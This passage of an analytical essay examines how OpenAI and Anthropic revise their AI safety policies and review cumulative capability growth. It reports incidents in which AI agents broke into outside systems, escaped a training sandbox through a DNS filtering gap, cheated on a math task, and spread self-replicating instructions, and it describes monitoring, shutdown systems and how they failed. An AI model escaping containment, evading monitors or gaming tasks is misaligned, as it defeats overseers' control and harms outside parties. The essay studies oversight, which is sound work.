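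In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta with a second version and listed twelve key changes. Some of them tightened the rules. AI self-improvement became its own category, and OpenAI would now examine each safeguard separately. It had previously rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now called flawed. Other changes loosened the rules by moving persuasion out of the framework, putting nuclear and radiological risks in a category for further research, giving less priority to safety drills, and setting out when OpenAI might relax its safeguards because of a competitor.

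The list omits one change. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum summary of the 2023 version, OpenAI was to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, so a 150-fold scale-up would have required at least seven rounds of tests. The 2025 version sets no such interval. In it, OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. That is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but OpenAI could have addressed it by adding a second trigger and keeping the first.

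OpenAI announced the next rewrite on August 18, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the company's models at that point as "approaching or reaching" the Critical thresholds, but OpenAI had only early evidence about one model, Astra, in cybersecurity.

OpenAI did not change its definition of the threshold. On September 1, it applied the two conditions it had published in April 2025 and concluded that Astra met the standard. A company that adjusted its thresholds whenever a model got close to them would have had a strong reason to adjust this one.

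OpenAI also tightened some of its practices. It extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and estimated that this would take about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored activity. In late September it canceled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this but objects that a private company should not be making such decisions.

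OpenAI had not, however, specified the safeguards for a Critical model in advance. In the four weeks between first suspecting that Astra was Critical and releasing it on September 3, the company decided what protections such a model needed and whether Astra had them. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for the previous model. This is a large improvement, but when OpenAI published the figures it did not say what rate would have been too low, so readers can only compare Astra with its predecessor.

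### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a standard can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints assuming that hot gas would not damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had.

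The ring had still sealed the joint, so the engineers analyzed the damage and judged it acceptable. More damage appeared on later flights, some of it worse. Each time, they found an explanation and widened the range of damage they would accept. Then NASA launched Challenger in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle, over the initial objections of engineers at the booster manufacturer, and a joint failed.

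Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. She found that the engineers and managers at NASA had mostly followed their organization's rules. They held reviews, collected data and recorded their reasons. Published reasons alone therefore can't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI is learning.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found a flaw in one of those reasons. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion reached a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so the damage officials had used to measure the joint's safety showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

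A policy revision differs from physical damage to an O-ring because it may correct a rule that was too cautious. The developers argue that their early rules were guesses. Anthropic says it set its original autonomy threshold so that it would have one in place while it learned more about the threats. Lindblom would have expected such guesses to be wrong and wanted people to revise them.

### Evidence of learning or erosion

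The reason for a revision can help show whether the old rule was stricter than necessary if it concerns the danger. The rules on recombinant DNA nearly all became looser, but researchers first tested for the harm people feared. Anthropic changed the autonomy threshold and the insider rule for reasons about danger, although it cites no new experiment for either in its log. It based the longer interval and the missing buffer on what its testers could manage, and it gave up the pause because of competitors. Reasons about testers or competitors can justify a change, but they do not show that the old rule was stricter than the danger required.

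The timing of revisions is weaker evidence than critics suggest. A vague threshold causes no trouble until a model gets near it, so developers who are honestly learning will also make many of their revisions then. Honest learning should instead show in the direction of the revisions. If the first rules were honest guesses, some should turn out too lax, and developers should tighten those as models approach them. OpenAI's wider monitoring fits this pattern. Anthropic's 2026 changes to its research threshold do not, since all of them made the threshold harder to reach.

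The most useful check would be for an outsider to apply Anthropic's 2025 policy to Mythos Preview and see whether that policy would have required anything the company did not do. If not, the revision gave up little protection. If the old policy would have stopped a release, someone should be able to say what people had learned since the policy was written that made the release safe.

Anthropic does not make this comparison easy. It promises to record how each version of the policy differs from the one before. To trace how the autonomy threshold went from an alarm to an assumption, a reader has to combine documents from 2023, 2024 and 2026. The log has no entry for the last step.

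## Do small steps give warning in time to correct a mistake?

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend revising their rules as a way to learn from experience. OpenAI makes the same argument for releasing models gradually, a practice it calls *iterative deployment*. It releases a model, sees what goes wrong while the consequences are still minor, and uses what it learns to make the next model safer.

The strongest argument for small steps at an AI developer is that they give warning in time to correct a mistake. This argument depends on much the same conditions as Lindblom's. People have to notice an error before they have taken many more steps, and still be able to undo it.

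### OpenAI's case for gradual release

The argument appears in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023. OpenAI used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan everything in advance. It wanted to release less powerful systems first and avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Gradual release would also give the public and governments time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low.

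A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, is even closer to Lindblom's branch method. In it, the company said it takes incremental steps "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states". The company said it had at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model, because it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, in which case experience with weaker models would teach developers little. It had since come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so developers could make the next system safer by learning from the current one.

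Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputed this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the company was already following the iterative approach when it released GPT-2 in stages. If he is right, a developer can hold a model back for a while and still learn by small steps.

OpenAI also qualified the argument. In 2023, it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers outweighed the benefits. In the later statement, it warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its latest proposal, a post in which the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for developers to show at each successive threshold that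 their safeguards are adequate before going further. They left the exact threshold open.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave another reason to expect enough time to correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguished new AI methods from the products people build with them and from the use of those products. Organizations change slowly even when methods improve suddenly. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs to benefit from it.

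Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study that found 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about how people use AI today.

The essay argues that where errors have serious consequences, people expand the use of AI only as fast as experience allows. Better software let self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

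Another of their examples shows why tests can't replace experience. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. Real use revealed the mistake, though presumably after it had harmed some patients.

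Narayanan and Kapoor want society to rely mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument about cybersecurity, where AI may for a brief period help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Resilience makes slow detection less dangerous, since an undetected attack does less damage to a well-defended target.

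The essay also depends on the claim that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development. In 2026, several of the most serious errors happened while developers were still training or testing their models. A hospital's caution about buying AI does not contain a model that breaks out of its test environment.

### OpenAI's pauses

During the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models exchanged messages through an internal service for fetching software, although the company had meant to keep the agents separate. The models also used the service to reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began responding to a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞.

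OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes this admission as too mild and argues that the monitoring OpenAI routinely applies to public use of its models would have caught the intrusion.

OpenAI first stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and then decided job by job which could resume. On August 18, it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run with tools. Under its new rules, staff who get an alert about a likely serious breach have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

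The monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make it less likely.

A month later, on September 20, another model reached the outside internet during a training exercise in which it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. An alert went out within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according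 to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. It announced this on September 25, and 日本時事新聞 dates the whole pause from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

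These events are the best evidence for learning by small steps. In July, models had broken into another company's systems before OpenAI responded, but in September OpenAI noticed a much less serious escape within minutes. The August changes may not fully explain the improvement, because the company was already monitoring its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It had also spent weeks that summer strengthening and attacking its own research systems without finding the gap that the agent used.

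The pauses were also limited. OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its other public services running in September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work, but neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than three weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

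After the September escape, OpenAI made it faster to stop a model. According to its *Safety* news page, the company introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping jobs, on November 9. Control Room cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the shared systems that run the models, so it works even if researchers haven't built a stop command into their programs. If Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop producing output.

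Hours can matter if a failure spreads from one agent to another. In September, OpenAI reported that it had found self-replicating instructions, which make a compromised agent pass them on. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) notes that the instructions had appeared only in simulated training and testing. If the number of affected agents doubled every ten minutes, starting from one, it would exceed 32,000 after two and a half hours but barely change in 35 seconds.

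The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic system gives the order, so Control Room can't help with an error that nobody has noticed.

### Errors that took months to come to light

| Error | Began | Came to light | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | September 20, 2026 | The same day | Less than 15 minutes |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government portal | June 2026 | September 2026, when the authorities learned of it | About three months |
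| A Claude model gains unauthorized access during a test (earliest known case) | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters do not run on contractor traffic | May 2025 | April 2026, when the gap ended | About eleven months |

The filters in the last row were not running on the platforms where contractors talk with Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer, so the mistake also removed the easiest way to notice that the blocking was off.

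Anthropic later used a Claude model to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. A defender of iterative deployment could fairly count this as an error that the company corrected before it did harm. But Anthropic admitted that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, so the good outcome depended partly on who happened to apply. It also thought the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered.

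Anthropic released at least five more models while the gap was open, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6. With the same filters missing, a contractor in early 2026 could presumably get answers from a much more capable model than a contractor in May 2025 could. An unnoticed error can become more dangerous as models improve, even if nobody makes a new mistake.

Anthropic could repair the filters without withdrawing those models, so counting releases overstates how hard this error was to correct. The count would be a better measure of how hard it is to correct a flaw in the training itself, because each new model might inherit the flaw. A developer matching Google DeepMind's pace of four releases in seven weeks would release about 27 models in eleven months.

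Repairs can be very fast once someone knows about a problem. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes. But the contractors' route in had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it had given access to Mythos Preview without biological filters.

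Anthropic found the three intrusions it disclosed in July only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Two of the affected companies, which Lindblom would have counted on as watchdogs, noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, 北京商报 reports. Anthropic made at least four models generally available between the January incident and its discovery in August.

Once Anthropic knew, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments, and paused nonessential training. This supports the argument for learning from failures, although the lesson came from a competitor.

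In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on a website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. TechSpot does not report when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the three-month delay is how long the government was unaware of it. Even if OpenAI knew much earlier, the delay weakens the claim that gradual progress lets society learn and adapt.

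TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another late disclosure. OpenAI replied that neither it nor other AI researchers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI has since published accounts of several incidents, including one in which a model trying to cheat on a mathematics task publicly posted a researcher's access token. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. Other developers can use these accounts to search for the same problem, as Anthropic did in July.

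### Learning inside the company

Internal deployment can be a sensible small step. A few thousand employees try a model before millions of members of the public do, and the developer can examine records of what the model did. OpenAI uses this period to see how a model behaves in real work before deciding whether to release it.

But outsiders learn much less from a model's internal use than from a public release, after which customers, security researchers and competitors can find faults and publish them. The legal process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight. Outside assessors with access to internal records can fill part of this gap.

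Internal models may also have fewer protections. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Transformer argued that models were running without guardrails inside AI companies. In that case, OpenAI had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. Such tests are useful, but they mean a model may be most dangerous when few people can observe it.

If a developer keeps its strongest model to itself, the public only has experience with weaker ones. Suppose a company's internal models are two generations ahead of its public ones. Users may discover a problem soon after a release, but by then the company will have built and used two newer models that might share it. If the company then skips a generation and releases its newest model, the public faces a larger step than the staff did.

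Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weakest for AI companies, which can adopt their own models much faster than a hospital can. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

### Steps that developers cannot undo

When OpenAI abandoned its September training run, it lost time and computing power but could start again. A developer can also withdraw a model that people use through its servers. In such cases, the harm depends on how long the developer takes to notice and stop the error. If a model gives dangerous help to two people a day and the developer withdraws it after 30 days, it will have helped 60 people.

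Withdrawing the model doesn't erase what those 60 people learned, recover stolen data, or repair computers already attacked.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using and copying them, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer also can't monitor what they do, so it is less likely to notice a problem. In the same example, the model could go on helping two people a day, or 730 a year, after the developer discovered the danger. OpenAI says that anyone thinking of sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious person might feasibly modify them.

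If someone stole the weights, the result would be much the same, though no one would have approved it. OpenAI also watches for *distillation*, in which someone trains another model to imitate a released one. Shutting down the original would not remove the imitation.

Publishing weights can still be reasonable, because a weak model may do little harm in anyone's hands and outside researchers can study it in ways they couldn't through a company's servers. But a developer who publishes a series of slightly stronger models can't withdraw the latest one if it turns out to be too dangerous. Publishing the weights of a model that people already use online also adds nothing to its measured capability, so a reviewer who looks only at increases in capability would not count it as a step.

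## What kind of review would catch a cumulative change?

Four releases that each use 3.5 times as much effective compute as the last will all avoid triggering a review set at a fourfold increase if reviewers compare each one only with its immediate predecessor. This sequence is a convenient test of a review design. A good design would make someone examine the total increase well before it reached 150-fold, and would be practical for a company that releases a model every few weeks.

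### A limit that does not move

Developers could hold every model to the same limit, however small a step it is from the previous model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit for the whole industry, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a definite safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Then they would agree on the next limit. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once the loss fell to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not know what they would be (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

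*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began solving open mathematical problems. If each new model after that lowered the loss by 0.02, a limit of 0.70 would stop the fourth, even though no single step was large. Measuring the loss is cheap, but a company that reaches the limit has to wait, and waiting is expensive.

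Comparing companies is harder. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models both give the right next word a probability of one quarter. The loss per token is 1.39 for a model that reads the word as one token, but 0.69 for a model that splits it into two tokens with a probability of one half each, although both predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim objects that a naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to any limit than it is. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, pointed out in a reply on December 4 that each company also tests its models on its own private code.

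Kaplan also argued that if developers cap only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". His evidence, as the Rupture Brief reports it, is that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss could stop the 3.5-fold sequence if the extra computation went into pretraining, but could miss it if the computation went into reinforcement learning. Reviewers would need Pachocki's "other measurements" to detect the second case.

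According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman's proposal for successive thresholds names no outside verifier, so a company that badly wants to continue might itself measure how close it is to the limit.

### Approvals that expire

Nuclear regulators in many countries require power plant operators to review each plant as a whole about every ten years, even if little has changed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) divides the review into 14 factors, including the condition of the equipment, the plant's procedures and its emergency planning. The agency recommends these reviews partly because routine checks of individual modifications can miss their cumulative effect. Reviewers also compare the plant with current standards, not just those in force when it opened.

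This is close to Etzioni's mixed scanning, with small decisions between broad surveys. But a nuclear review can take up to about three years, and AI developers could not wait ten years for the next one. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would grow about 3.5 billion-fold over those ten years.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are the nearest equivalent at an AI developer, but Anthropic does not say that its models lose their approval if a report is late. If approvals did expire, the developer would bear the burden of delay, because it would have to stop using a model until the review was finished.

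Reviews held only on a schedule would catch the 3.5-fold sequence late. With a release every two months and a review every six, effective compute would have grown 43-fold by the review. If the approval also expired after fourfold growth since the last full review, the second release would trigger a new one. The reviewers would still have to look at the whole period. A Risk Report has to explain changes in safeguards since the previous report, but the policy does not require a comparison with models from, say, two years earlier.

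About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review could reveal a missed deadline, but it would not reveal a large increase in capability that had gone through all the right procedures.

METR has tried a broader kind of periodic review. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out plans for regular assessments of whole companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running without permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. This kind of review can reveal changes that no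 single release would, such as staff gradually giving agents more access.

### Safety cases tied to live indicators

An expiry date is a guess about when an argument will stop being true. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed a way to detect when that happens. The developer links each claim in a safety case to a measurement and sets a limit for it. When a measurement crosses its limit, software identifies the claims that depend on it, and people decide how to revise them. The researchers took the method from work on self-driving cars and demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model could not help much with cyberattacks.

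Suppose a safety case requires a model to refuse at least 98 percent of dangerous requests. A model that starts at 99 percent and loses a point with each release will fall below the limit two releases later. Nobody has to notice the trend, because every release must meet the same limit.

Whether this design catches the 3.5-fold sequence depends on the starting point from which the developer measures growth. Growth since the safety case was written would cross a fourfold limit at the second release, but growth since the previous release never would. Anthropic's pilot report on Opus 4 included indicators of both kinds in its list of circumstances that would cast doubt on the argument.

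This design takes a lot of work at the start but saves work later, and it depends on the original argument being right. The indicators can also fail together with the safeguards. For example, the setting that turned off Anthropic's bioweapon filters on contractor traffic also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations, so an indicator that counted those conversations would have shown a reassuring zero for eleven months.

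OpenAI wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would be a natural time for developers to check the indicators, since a model can change greatly during a run.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has put its 2019 idea about software updates into practice. Congress authorized this in December 2022, and the agency published detailed guidance for AI two years later. A manufacturer can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

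The FDA asks manufacturers to compare the changed device with the original and to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes. The law also keeps the baseline from shifting when another manufacturer uses the device as a predicate. That manufacturer has to compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one that has since changed under the plan.

A frontier developer could write a similar plan allowing, for example, tenfold total growth in effective compute, with named tests and permitted uses. The first 3.5-fold release would fit within that limit. The second would bring the total to 12.25-fold and need a new review. The limit has to apply to the total because allowing "up to fourfold per release" would approve the whole sequence in advance.

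Most of the work comes at the beginning, which suits a company with frequent releases. But a maker of stroke-detection software knows what its next version is supposed to do, whereas Pachocki expects new abilities that he can't name. A reviewer can't sensibly approve those in advance. The plan would need to end whenever a model showed an important ability that the plan didn't cover, so someone would have to be looking for such abilities.

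### Outside reviewers with continuing access

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about a company's monitoring or how its staff respond to alarming behavior.

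Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

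A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company under differing terms: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Reviewer | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments; Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
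| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
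| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behavior | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can't publish results about that model. This restriction matters for cumulative change because a company's largest advance may be in a model it never releases. The full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has delayed models before, so a private finding could still have an effect.

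Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. By December 4 it had used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

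METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of an outside review of accumulated change. METR staff compared Anthropic's recent progress with a fixed period, March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team concluded that the company was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's capability index, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies roughly two years of earlier progress in one year.

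The review also showed how much a public report can leave out. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. The two versions were compatible, but a reader of the public one could easily have imagined a wider margin.

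Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and that METR accepted no payment from Anthropic. The review amounted to about half a year of one person's work, which is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. But if a company releases a model every two weeks, five more could appear before the reviewers finish.

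Readers could not check much of the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could at least disclose where the redactions mattered. METR also worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

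In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR acknowledges the social ties. Authority matters most for the 3.5-fold sequence, because an embedded reviewer could notice the sequence, including any steps that only company staff could use, and tell the company or the public, but could not stop the next release.

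### Limits set by law

A government review could catch a cumulative change. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should probably eventually decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is good enough. At present, Anthropic decides both for itself.

In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the bill was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would increase 27-fold in that time.

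A speed limit would not by itself ensure that anyone reviewed the total change. If the law allowed ninefold growth a year, a developer could legally make a 3.5-fold release about every seven months and reach 150-fold growth in a little over two years. Reviewers would have more time to examine each model, but the limit would not require them to compare it with the first.

Officials would also need to measure the speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's index was rising at 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier rate, depending on the assumptions used. If the law had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate, even reviewers with eleven weeks of access could not have said confidently whether Anthropic had complied. A limit on training computation would be easier to enforce, but developers could still improve their models through better algorithms.

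### Rushed reviews, old standards and weak tests

Full reviews can become rushed, which is why Anthropic lengthened the interval between them. Their standards also go out of date, and reviewers have to rely on the same saturated tests as everyone else. The review designs address different objections, and some solve one problem but make another worse.

| Design | Reviews become rushed | Standards go out of date | Tests are weak |
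|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Helps, if the measurement is quick | Makes this worse | No help |
| Expiring approval | Makes this worse if the period is short | Helps, because each review can adopt newer standards | Helps only if reviewers have time to build new tests |
| Live indicators | Helps, because people revise only the affected claims | Some help, if people replace old indicators | Some help, by adding evidence from real use |
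| Changes approved in advance | Helps, because one review covers several releases | Helps if the plan has an end date | No help |
| Embedded reviewers | No help, and their work takes time too | Some help, since they can say when a standard is obsolete | Helps, through internal data and their own tests |
| Legal speed limit | Helps | No help | Helps, by giving researchers time to build harder tests |

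Requiring a full review when the total change since the last one reaches a set threshold is the easiest way to avoid rushed reviews. In the 3.5-fold sequence, this requires two full reviews for four releases, so the developer can spend twice as long on each review as it could if it fully reviewed every release.

Outside reviewers also need time. METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report on May 8, more than ten weeks after the report came out and a month after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. The review was useful, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, but it came too late to influence the decision to give staff the next model.

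Replacing an old standard can leave reviewers unable to compare new models with earlier ones. Developers can avoid this by keeping the old models and running each new test on them. The hospital-software simulation gives some support for comparing with several earlier versions, since that worked reasonably well whether the first program was good or poor. Running new tests on old models takes extra computation, though far less than training a model, and would give reviewers a record covering several years even if no single test stays in use that long.

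Better access only partly solves the problem of weak tests. When METR reviewed the February report, it already had its own estimates of the length of tasks that several Claude models could complete, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). By November it also had Anthropic's internal data, but its estimates of the speedup were still very uncertain.

Lindblom would add that no review sees everything, however long it takes. He preferred many partial reviewers, each protecting something the others neglect, and OpenAI's four assessors look a little like that. But Lindblom relied on people coming forward to defend neglected values, as the toll-road owners did in his highway example, and none of the four assessors focuses on how capability grows over successive models. METR took up that question at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the closest outsiders have come is METR's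 calculation from the record of pretraining loss, which METR could make only because OpenAI chose to publish that record.
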